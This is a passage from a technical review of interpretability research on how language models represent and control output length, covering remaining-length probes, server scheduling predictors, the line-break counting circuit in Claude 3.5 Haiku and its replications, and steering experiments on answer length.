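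Excluding answers that reached 1,024 tokens adds to the problem. At token 900, no answer in the data had more than 124 tokens left, and a probe could learn this limit even though the model had no such limit when it wrote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exclusion removed less than 0.5% of GSM8K answers, so it can hardly have affected those results. But it removed about 15% of the answers on MATH and between 31% and 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. The errors on those two datasets probably understate the errors a probe would make in ordinary use.

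### From one kind of prompt to another

A probe can score well on school maths by learning what makes school maths answers long. To see whether the same direction in the hidden states works elsewhere, Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict the remaining length on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. They counted a probe as successful if its error was lower than that of always predicting the median from the new dataset's own answers.

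Probes trained on ordinary language succeeded in 29 of 44 tests, including 10 of 18 on the counting tasks. Probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded in only 2 of 28 tests, and in none of the 22 on ordinary language. In both successes, a probe trained on Count was tested on Countdown.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the counting tasks let a probe rely on too narrow a feature. The length of a counting answer depends on one number in the prompt, so a probe can predict it from any direction that correlates with that number. Countdown may be even easier. When the model has just written "57", it has 57 more numbers to write, so the probe could get the remaining length from the last number alone. On Count, it would have to subtract the last number from n. Neither method works for predicting the length of an explanation, but the extra step on Count would explain why the Llama probe missed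 by 34.4 tokens there and by only 4.4 on Countdown.

The probes trained on ordinary language must use something more general, but they often predicted only modestly well. On Count, the Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 100.4 tokens, which is better than the 117.8 from guessing the median but far worse than the 35.1 from a probe trained on Count itself. Elapsed length could also transfer in this way, so these results don't show that the probe has found an estimate of the length still to come.

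A probe can fail this test even if its direction is still useful on the new dataset. The median comes from the new dataset's answers, so it already has the right scale, while the probe's predictions are scaled to its training data. A probe trained on long answers could track progress through short ones correctly and still fail because all its predictions were too high. This may be why GSM8K, which has short answers, was the hardest dataset. Probes trained on other ordinary-language datasets succeeded there in 2 of 6 tests, compared with 27 of 38 elsewhere. A constant offset wouldn't lower the correlations that Dong and colleagues used, which may be one reason their probes transferred well between collections of questions.

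### The jump at "Wait"

Models sometimes interrupt an answer with "Wait" and go back over a mistake. If the hidden state contains an up-to-date estimate of the remaining length, that estimate should increase at this point, which a countdown can't do.

Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in its GSM8K test answers, so Merzouk and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers. They measured how much the probe's prediction changed from the previous token to "Wait", and compared each change with the changes at 100 other tokens. The comparison tokens came from similar positions in other answers on which the probe was about equally accurate.

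On average, the prediction rose by 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the comparison tokens, close to the drop of 1 expected from a correct countdown. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens. In one answer, it rose from 71 to 277 when 802 tokens were still to come, which was closer but still far too low.

Merzouk and colleagues raise the objection that the probe may simply respond to the word "Wait". If "Wait" usually comes well before the end of an answer in the training data, a linear probe can learn to add about 70 tokens to its estimate whenever the word appears. This would be easy to learn because the probe's input includes the embedding layer, which directly identifies the current word. The comparison tokens were other words, so they don't rule this out.

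Comparing occurrences of "Wait" with one another would be a better test. If the jump were larger when the model went on to write a long correction and smaller when it carried on almost at once, the word alone couldn't explain the difference. The test would still be weak, because there are only 55 cases and all of them come from the half of the answers on which the probe was least accurate. Harder problems, on which larger models also make and correct mistakes, would provide more cases.

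### Predictors built to schedule servers

Engineers were predicting output length before interpretability researchers began studying it. A server that processes several requests in one batch and waits for the longest to finish wastes computation on the shorter ones. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) found in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* that 66% of the tokens generated in such batches were redundant.

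One study fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, to read a request and output only the predicted length of its answer. A separate run then wrote the answer. The training target was the length of the longest of four sampled answers, because underestimates cause more trouble than overestimates. The predictions were off by 63 tokens on average. Grouping requests by predicted length raised the number processed per second by 86%, compared with 107% when the true lengths were used.

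In *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to predict answer length. According to *Robust Length Prediction*, they trained a predictor based on BERT, a small model for reading text, to estimate the length from the prompt alone, and the server ran the jobs with the shortest predicted answers first. This kind of predictor is a useful comparison for probes because it has no access to the hidden states of the model that writes the answer.

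*Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAIL, a system that also predicts remaining length from hidden states. It updates its prediction after every token that Llama-3-8B writes. A network with 512 hidden units takes the hidden state from layer 11 and assigns probabilities to ten ranges of remaining length, each about 51 tokens wide, up to 512 tokens. Layers 10 to 15 gave the best predictions, which roughly matches the middle-layer peak that Dong and colleagues found.

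The network's predictions varied a great deal from one token to the next, so TRAIL smooths them in two steps:

1. It moves about 2% (1/51) of the probability in each range to the range below, because one token fewer remains.
2. It multiplies the result by the network's new probabilities and rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that after step 1 only two ranges are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that the network now gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the old and new probabilities for each range gives 0.28 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.61 and 0.39, so the new prediction shifts the earlier estimate without replacing it.

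On prompts from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, TRAIL's error was 2.66 times lower than that of a BERT predictor. The ratio doesn't isolate the value of the hidden states, because TRAIL also had access to the answer so far, while BERT had only the prompt. Step 1 is also a countdown that Shahout and colleagues built in, so the smoothed estimate would fall over time even if the hidden states contained no information about progress.

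In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) also predicted the remaining length at each token, using 1,000 Alpaca prompts and three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their predictors was a graph network, which treats a model's layers as connected nodes and learns how to combine them. Merzouk and colleagues consider this study the closest earlier work to their own. Among other things, they added the median and countdown baselines.

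*OUTLETS* predicts the remaining length with the help of a draft model, which some servers already run to speed up generation. In this technique, called speculative decoding, the small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The *OUTLETS* draft model takes hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer of the main model and processes them with its own attention layer. A small network then predicts the remaining length from the output. The table compares the errors of this method, in tokens, with those of an ordinary network applied to the main model's hidden states, both for Llama-3.1-8B.

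| Prompts | BERT, before writing | Network on hidden states, before writing | *OUTLETS*, before writing | Network on hidden states, during writing | *OUTLETS*, during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 132.8 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 90.4 | 67.6 |
| Alpaca | 102.9 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 39.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 126.7 | 92.4 | 70.6 | 48.0 | 38.8 |

Before the model starts writing, the largest difference is usually between BERT and the predictors that use hidden states. During writing, *OUTLETS* also clearly outperforms the ordinary network. These results exclude answers longer than 2,048 tokens. In a separate test with a limit of 4,096, a version trained only on chat data for Qwen3-30B-A3B missed by 398 tokens on GSM8K and by 507 on the programming problems of HumanEval. The best constant guess would miss by about 600 and 660 tokens respectively, estimated from the standard deviations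 and assuming roughly normal distributions. Some of the information therefore carries over from chat to maths and code.

Faster serving is poor evidence of accurate prediction. When the *OUTLETS* scheduler put the shortest requests first using BERT's predictions, 99% of short requests finished within 46.3 seconds, even though the predictions were off by 308 tokens on average. That time was 46.1 seconds with the true lengths and 91.7 seconds with no predictor. The scheduler mainly needs to separate short requests from long ones, so a rough ordering is enough. *LEAP* (2026), a scheduling paper, also warns that a lower prediction error does not by itself establish better serving.

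The accuracy of these systems is also weaker evidence of what the main model represents than a linear probe's accuracy would be. The *OUTLETS* draft model has its own attention layer, so it can compare positions, count tokens and compute features that the main model never represents. Removing the draft decoder increased the error more than removing any other component did, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from processing the hidden states further rather than from an estimate already present in them.

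Hidden states from the model that writes the answer seem to offer a way round this difficulty, since they might reveal habits that the prompt's text doesn't. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict Vicuna's answer lengths from the hidden states of different models. A small network using Vicuna's own states was off by 73 tokens, while the same kind of network using states from GPT-2 or the original LLaMA was off by 127. This gap may exaggerate how much more Vicuna's states reveal, because the GPT-2 and LLaMA predictors had identical scores on all three measures, which suggests that both had failed to learn and were giving nearly the same number every time.

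The difference disappeared when Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model with a special token for predicting length. LLaMA's predictions were then off by 81 tokens, Vicuna's by 84 and GPT-2's by 92. LLaMA predicted the length of Vicuna's answers slightly better than Vicuna did, which means that the prompt must give any competent reader much of the information needed to predict those lengths. To show that a model's hidden states contain an estimate of how long its own output will be, a probe would have to predict length better than an equally capable model that has read the same prompt and learned how long the first model's answers usually are.

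## How does a model work out the space left on a line?

Court rulings, old emails and source code often keep every line within a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and how many more will fit. This is a small version of the problem of ending an answer at the right length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line. They trained probes and also changed the model's hidden states to check whether the model uses the information the probes find.

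A line break is a token, called a newline, so a model starts a new line the same way it ends an answer, by choosing the next token. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary within the limit. The text never states the width, and the model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many characters the token has. Even so, by the third line Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

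Earlier lines reveal the width. Each line break shows that the last word fitted and that the next one would not have. The opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, narrows the range quickly:

| Line | Characters | Characters if the next word had been included |
|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | 42 |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | 42 |
| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | 49 |
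| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | 41 |

The second line shows that the width is at least 40, and the fourth shows that it is less than 41. Gurnee and colleagues did not test how close Haiku comes to this ideal inference. The model may use the longest line so far or give more weight to recent lines.

### Adding up the characters

Each token's embedding already contains information about its length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1) combine these lengths into a character count for the current line.

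Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that shows how attention can add. It gives a fixed share of its attention, α, to each token since the last newline and the rest to the newline itself, which contributes nothing. The head's output is then

α × (length of the first token + length of the second token + …)

With α = 0.05 and three tokens of 4, 6 and 4 characters, the output is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. Every character adds the same amount to the output, whereas in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, where the signal was 1/t, each new token changed the output less than the one before. But the shares of attention can't add up to more than 1, so this head works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens, or 20 in the example.

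Haiku's real heads make cruder estimates and divide the work. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the newline, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its attention spreads over the preceding four to eight tokens. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the output indicates about 40 characters. A correction raises this estimate if the tokens are long and lowers it if they are short. Other heads make the same kind of estimate at different distances from the newline.

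Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these scores would mean typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

A linear probe on the whole residual stream after layer 1 reaches 0.985. Another set of probes, which assigns a probability to each count from 1 to 150, has a typical error of 5 characters, about the length of one token. The count becomes more precise over the next few layers. The error is probably smaller on short lines, because the model represents small counts more finely than large ones.

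### Why the count lies on a curve

To see how Haiku represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its hidden states at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions held 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still read the count from such a curve, just as height on a spiral staircase shows how many steps someone has climbed.

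The researchers also used a method that breaks hidden states into "features", each active only in certain contexts. Ten of these features track the character count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and grow wider as the count rises.

A curve separates neighbouring counts better because the model can't make its hidden states arbitrarily large. Most transformers also rescale the hidden state before each attention module and MLP, which removes much of the information in its overall size. The table compares three ways to arrange 150 counts when no vector can be longer than 1.

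| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 0.042 |
| Curve that circles once in two dimensions and seven times in two more | 0.209 |

These shapes are idealised. The two curves close up, putting 150 next to 1, whereas a real model would have to leave a gap. But they show why extra dimensions help. With the same limit on size, neighbouring counts are about 16 times further apart on the last curve than on the line. If random variation in the hidden state moves a point by 0.05, a count on the line can be off by 3 or 4, while a point on the last curve is still closest to its correct position.

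Because the curve winds, counts that differ more can lie closer together. On the last curve, counts that differ by 11 are 1.45 apart, but counts that differ by 21 are only 0.61 apart, because the faster circle has almost completed a turn. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku, where the vectors for two counts become less similar as the counts move apart, then more similar again. They call this ringing and show that it follows naturally from fitting many distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

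### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, where a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous newline. In the middle of a line, the count for the current line is at the current token and the width is at an earlier one, so an attention head has to compare the two.

The head can do this through its attention score, the dot product of query and key. If the count and the width were each represented as a distance along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product. For a count of 34, the product would be 1,360 with a width of 40 and 1,700 with a width of 50. The score would also keep rising as the line filled up, without peaking near the limit.

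On a circle, where count i has the angle ωi and width k has the angle ωk, the dot product is cos(ω(k − i)), which is highest when the two are equal. A head can also rotate one of the circles by ωd before comparing them:

score = cos(ω(k − i − d))

This score peaks when exactly d characters are left, whatever the width. Rotary encoding uses the same mathematics for the distance between tokens, but its designers fixed the rotation in advance, while Haiku learned its rotation in training. Extra turns make the score's peak narrower. When the number of characters left differs from d by 6, the score is 0.97 of its maximum on the plain circle but only 0.39 on the curve with seven extra turns.

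Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this rotation and call them boundary heads. They measured the cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and widths, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the similarity between a count and a width never exceeded about 0.25. After they applied a boundary head's query and key weights, the similarity reached nearly 1, and each count matched best with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

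A single boundary head gives an ambiguous result, since one of them produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads, each with a different offset d, and their summed output distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in this estimate of the characters left. Features that signal an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model's layers.

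### Does the next word fit?

The model also needs the length of a word it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states about 90% of the way through the model, separately for each number of characters left and for each length of the next token, up to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding a vector from each set preserves both numbers, and a single linear formula can check whether the next token is too long.

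On real text, a formula built from these averages predicted newlines fairly well. In a pair of positions where only one was followed by a newline, it scored that one higher 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. In the mechanism the researchers describe, Haiku checks the length of the word it is most likely to write. It doesn't appear to shift probability to the newline from every word that would be too long for the line.

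Take a document wrapped at 40 characters whose current line reads "Four score and seven years ago our", with "ancestors" as the likeliest next word. If every word is one token, and each token after the first includes the space before it, the steps are as follows:

| Quantity | Where Haiku represents it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token lengths | embeddings | 4, 6, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4 |
| Characters used | built up in the first two layers | 34 |
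| Line width | at the last newline | 40 |
| Characters left | about a third of the way through the layers | 6 |
| Next word with its space | late layers | 10 |

The word "ancestors" takes 10 characters with its space, and only 6 are left on the line, so the model should write a newline. The word "kings" would take 6 and just fit. The decision also depends on how accurately the model counts the characters already on the line. If the count were 5 too low, the model would calculate that 11 were left, and "ancestors" would seem to fit.

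### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it from the hidden state at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also tried removing random dimensions.

A more precise test used a text wrapped at 50 characters, in which the last line ends "also called" and the next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, so 8 are left, and "aluminum" needs 10 with its space and full stop. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.79. The researchers then replaced the part of the hidden state that represents 42 with the part that represents another count c:

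new hidden state = h − (average for count 42) + (average for count c)

They did this in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, and set the earlier token's count 6 characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to affect whether the model broke the line. Both tests also worked on the two dimensions that represent the characters left.

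This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because removing the count damages line breaking and little else, and replacing it changes the decision as the proposed mechanism predicts. However, the replacement tests used a single prompt, and the researchers did not intervene in the same way on the final step, the comparison with the next word. They base their account of that step on how the averages are arranged and how individual features influence the result, and they say it must be incomplete because many words consist of several tokens.

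### Inputs that disrupt the count

If heads count from the last newline, text that draws their attention elsewhere should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a git diff, a list of changes to code. In a diff, it can make sense to count from the marker instead of the newline.

When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the lines, the heads divided their attention between "@@" and the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and a newline usually remained the most likely token. The few pairs that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||".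 Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

The same insertion changed Haiku's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. Its answers depended on the length of the text after "@@", as they would if the model had restarted its count there.

### The same count in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's hidden states, so they have looked for the count in models with public weights. The earliest attempt, Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (January 2026), is an unfinished web page. It contains a claimed result contrary to Anthropic's, followed by placeholder text, so it provides no evidence either way.

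A month later Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published a fuller web report, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often the model's most likely next token was a newline where one belonged. They also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe's R² | Layer of the best probe |
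|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

No model could score 100%, because whether a line breaks depends on the next word, which is often unpredictable. The measure also leaves out newlines predicted in the wrong places, so a model would not lose points for predicting too many.

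Probes on the two Pythia models score almost the same, but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many newlines, so a probe's score doesn't show how well a model uses the information. The smaller model may fail at a later step, such as the comparison with the line width or the guess at the next word. Size alone doesn't explain success, since the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, does far worse than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, though the two families also differ in other ways, such as how they encode position.

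Most of the open models store the count on a smooth curve, as Haiku does, but T-Tech reports two differences. Haiku already has an accurate count in its first two layers, while the best layer in the open models was never one of the first two. Three dimensions held 94% to 98% of the variation in every open model except GPT-2, while Haiku needed six dimensions to hold 95%.

The difference in dimensions may come from the texts. Every line in the T-Tech test was 150 characters wide, so the number of characters used determined the number left, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other. The Anthropic researchers varied the width, which separates the two counts. A single width might also produce a simpler curve. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, the curve made one full turn every 154 to 155 characters, close to T-Tech's line width. The T-Tech report is informal and includes no interventions,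 so it shows that open models have a similar readable count but not that they use it.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. Like T-Tech, they found that the count was easiest to read at layer 5 and that three dimensions held 97% of its variation, although they also used lines of 150 characters for this part. Removing those three dimensions raised the average line-breaking error at that width from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions made no difference.

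Their results also show that this explanation is incomplete. They trained probes that could read the count as a helix, a curve that circles in two dimensions while rising in a third. Removing the directions these probes used had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, so the model probably has the same information in other directions as well.

In another experiment, Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its count followed an ideal helix more closely, without training it on where to break lines. The average error over widths up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on wrapped text. But copying only the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must come from other changes caused by the training.

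### From a line to a whole answer

Keeping a whole answer within a length limit seems to require the same steps, but a circuit for lines might not work at that scale, for several reasons.

The most obvious difference between a line and a full answer is length. At 4.5 characters per token, a line of 80 characters has about 18 tokens, and each newline restarts the count. A 500-word answer has about 650 tokens and may contain nothing that resets the count. The counting heads in Haiku described above respond within a few tokens of a newline, and the model's features become less precise as the count grows. Llama also gets worse at breaking lines as they get wider. An ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variation in the relevant dimensions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when Todd and colleagues extend the range to 300. They had fitted the helix to the shorter lines, so some of this drop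 is expected.

Line widths are also easier to learn than total lengths. A document repeats its width on every line, whereas a request for 500 words usually comes without earlier answers of that length to copy. During training, the model gets feedback at every line break, and a 500-word text wrapped at 80 characters has around 40 lines but only one end. Most texts probably don't state their length in advance.

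The Anthropic researchers who found the circuit made little progress at first, when they used probes and interventions without features, because they had trained probes for mixtures such as position combined with line width, which Haiku keeps separate. A probe for the remaining length of a whole answer could miss the mechanism for the same reason, if the model stores the target length and the elapsed length separately and compares them only at a later layer.

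A follow-up study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), tested word targets, though only for single sentences. It gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets below 11 words, almost all the sentences had exactly the right length. For 24-word targets, the median error was still less than 4 words.

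To find where the model keeps the target, they paired requests that differed only in the number of words, such as 5 and 10. They let the model write the first four words of the longer sentence, then replaced the hidden state at "-word" in the prompt with the state from the shorter request. If that state carries the target, the model should become more likely to write "telescope" as the fifth word. It did when they replaced the state between about layers 4 and 18, but the effect almost disappeared in later layers. The model must therefore read the target from this token by layer 18.

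At layer 18, three heads attend strongly to "-word" while the model writes. One head's output peaks fairly early in the sentence, another's in the middle and the third's just before the end, much like the boundary heads with different offsets in Haiku. The combined output of the three heads grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

The same heads also respond to lengths that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would be about as long. Replacing the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made it predict a correspondingly shorter third string. In these prompts, the positions within a string and the target lengths lie on matching curves, as the counts and widths do in Haiku. Near the ends of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku poems, the heads' outputs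 also resemble their sentence-ending pattern, though Dunefsky and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the strongest matches.

This is good evidence that a language model can compare its position with a word target roughly as Haiku compares a count with a line width. It is only partly independent, because two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study. The interventions changed where the target was stored, while the evidence that the three heads count down comes from the size of their outputs. The test measured when the model wrote the requested last word, not when it emitted the end-of-sequence token, and did not include answers of several hundred words.

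## Does changing the length signal change how much a model writes?

When the Anthropic researchers replaced the character count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, its line breaking changed as their account predicted. Interventions on the length of whole answers have been cruder. Researchers have pushed hidden states along a probe's direction or multiplied a few units by a large number. Both methods change how much a model writes, but other explanations also fit the results.

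### Pushing along the probe's direction

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the weights of their remaining-length probe for GSM8K. The probe reads the hidden states of all layers at once, so its weight vector contains one slice for each layer. They chose a layer, scaled its slice to unit norm and added α times the result to the hidden state at every position while the model wrote.

A positive α directly raises the probe's estimate of how many tokens remain, and a negative α lowers it. The researchers tried layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32, with strengths from −12 to +12, on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. Every run used the same prompts and random seed, so they could compare each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same problem.

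Layer 24 gave the clearest results:

| α | Mean length, in tokens | Average ratio to unsteered length | Negative log-likelihood | Answers reaching 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 110.6 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| −8 | 155.3 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 212.7 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227.1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240.0 | 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 282.9 | 1.21 | 0.26 | 2.1% |
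| +12 | 741.2 | 2.99 | 0.33 | 58.0% |

The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. A value of 0.18 corresponds to a typical token probability of 84%, and 0.31 to 73%. The text therefore stayed fairly ordinary between −8 and +8, while its mean length rose from 155 to 283 tokens. The extra answers that ran to the limit at +8 account for only about 13 of the 56 added tokens, assuming they would otherwise have been of average length.

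The other two layers behaved much less predictably. At layer 8, a strength of +4 should have lengthened the answers, but it shortened them from 232 to 202 tokens on average, while at +8, 82.5% of them reached the limit. At layer 16, +4 was enough to make 67% reach the limit. Strong negative steering produced short but very improbable text. At layer 8, for example, −8 reduced the mean to 22 tokens, with a typical token probability of about 3%. Only −4 shortened answers at these layers without much damage.

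Part of the problem may be that the probe's slices for all layers were trained together, so one slice may partly correct for another and mean little by itself. A separate probe for each layer would be a better source of steering vectors.

Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results for all three layers. The changes in length are too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the smooth relationship between strength and length needs to be confirmed on another model or dataset.

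They also didn't steer with random vectors of the same size. Small pushes in opposite directions usually have opposite effects, whatever the direction, so the opposite effects they note for positive and negative strengths at layer 24 are only weak evidence that the direction represents length. A random vector that affects length at all has an even chance of lengthening answers when α is positive.

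The size of the effect doesn't match the simplest account either, which is that the model stops when its estimate of the remaining length reaches zero. If that were so, doubling α should double the number of tokens gained or lost. At layer 24, increasing α from +4 to +8 raised the gain from 13 tokens to 56, and going from −4 to −8 raised the loss from 14 tokens to 72. These results don't support the idea that the model uses such an estimate, but they don't rule it out, because later layers transform the vector nonlinearly.

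### Multiplying single units

Moon and colleagues intervened much earlier in the model, on the attention output of the second layer. They took the units that best predicted the step number and multiplied their values by factors such as −10, −5, 5 and 10. They did this at every output token, because doing it only at the first token didn't control the length.

In Llama-2-13B with the priming prompt, positive factors shortened the summaries and negative factors lengthened them. For one 22-word sentence reporting that an Armenian footballer might miss a match, the model normally wrote a 7-word summary. Multiplying the ten best units by 5 or 10 shortened it to 6 words by turning "match against Russia" into "Russia match". A factor of −5 gave 10 words and −10 gave 19, mostly because the model copied more of the source. Multiplying the ten units that predicted the step number worst left the summary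 unchanged.

These directions make sense if the units help represent how much the model has written. If a unit's value moves away from zero as the summary grows, multiplying it by 10 should make the summary seem longer than it is, so the model should finish sooner. A negative factor reverses the value's sign, which could make it seem that the summary has barely started. But multiplying by 10 removed only one word in this example, so the model can't depend heavily on these ten units alone.

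The comparison with the worst units is a useful but imperfect control. Multiplying a value close to zero hardly changes it, so some of those units may have had little effect because their values changed less. A fairer control would change other units by the same amount.

The effect also depended on the prompt. With the priming prompt, scaling a single unit was enough to change the length fairly consistently. With the prompt that gives no length and the one that gives only the number of tokens to delete, scaling by positive factors did not shorten the summaries. After fine-tuning on summarization, scaling worked with all three prompts.

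Models with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, responded reliably to scaling only after the researchers fine-tuned them. These included newer models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Yet probes read the step number from them about as accurately as from Llama-2, so a signal can be easy to read even when scaling its best units does little. The newer models also differ from Llama-2 in their training, so the attention design may not be the cause of the weaker response.

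Units that the researchers found using summaries also changed the length of German translations and story endings, so they are less likely to represent something specific to shortening sentences.

The evidence on quality is mixed. With priming, scaling increased the overlap with the dataset's reference summaries, partly because it brought the outputs closer to them in length. In the fine-tuned model, which already wrote summaries of about the right length, large scaling factors reduced the overlap.

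Moon and colleagues also had 80 people rate summaries from 1 to 5, using 100 examples for each setting. Multiplying the units by 10 lowered the average informativeness score from 3.70 to 3.63 without fine-tuning and from 3.31 to 3.19 with it. Conciseness scores hardly changed. The reference summaries scored about the same as the model's normal ones, so the ratings may not detect modest differences.

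Negative factors usually made summaries longer, but a factor of −10 sometimes broke the output and made it much shorter than normal. One summary was only "S.", and another was the single string "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy."

### Other ways to change the length

An intervention can change length without changing any estimate of it, and the possible explanations predict different outputs:

| What the intervention changes | Expected effect on the answer |
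|---|---|
| An estimate of remaining length | The stopping point moves by about as many tokens as the estimate changes |
| Verbosity | The wording changes from early on, but the answer is still complete |
| The end-of-sequence score | The wording stays much the same, but the answer stops early or continues past its natural end |
| The computation in general | The text becomes repetitive or incoherent, and random vectors of the same size have similar effects |

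Adding a vector for brevity to a model's hidden states can control the length of its output, even though the vector contains no count. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built one from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included an instruction such as "The answer should be brief". They took the difference between each pair's hidden states at the last prompt token, averaged these differences, and added the result to one layer of Phi-3 at every position.

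Without steering, the model answered a request for a film plot with 324 words. At steering strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40, it wrote 228, 203, 81 and 23 words. A vector for verbosity had the opposite effect. The 23-word answer was a complete sentence that still included the dream, the fight and the superpower the request had asked for, so the model had compressed the plot rather than stopped partway through it.

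The brevity vector also helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences, but any push towards shorter answers would help with an upper limit. Exact targets are a harder test. Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each target from one to five sentences, and adding the matching vector significantly improved accuracy for four of the five. With a target of four sentences, answer lengths also clustered more tightly around four, which general brevity doesn't easily explain. But the prompt also asked for that number of sentences, so the vector may only have strengthened the effect of the instruction. Adding the three-sentence vector when the prompt asks for five sentences would show whether the vector specifies a length independently of the prompt.

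Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into separate features, might help distinguish features that encode a specific number from those that encode a general preference for brevity. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) lists the features most active when a prompt asks for one, two or three sentences, and suggests that some encode finer control of length or formatting. Their activity alone doesn't show whether they encode a number or a preference for brevity, or whether they affect when the model stops writing.

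Lowering the end-of-sequence token's score by δ, with the other scores unchanged, multiplies the odds of stopping by e^(−δ). The effect on length depends on how clear the ending is. If the stopping probability is a constant 1% per token, δ = 2 lowers it to about 0.14% and raises the mean length from 100 tokens to about 730. At a clear ending, where the probability is 99%, the same change lowers it only to 93%, so the model still usually stops.

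This is why task accuracy matters in the GSM8K experiment. Raising the end-of-sequence score enough to remove a third of the text should make many answers stop before they reach a result. A verbosity vector should mostly preserve the result, although skipping steps could cause mistakes. Merzouk and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under steering. Counting how many of the shortened answers gave a final result would help distinguish these explanations.

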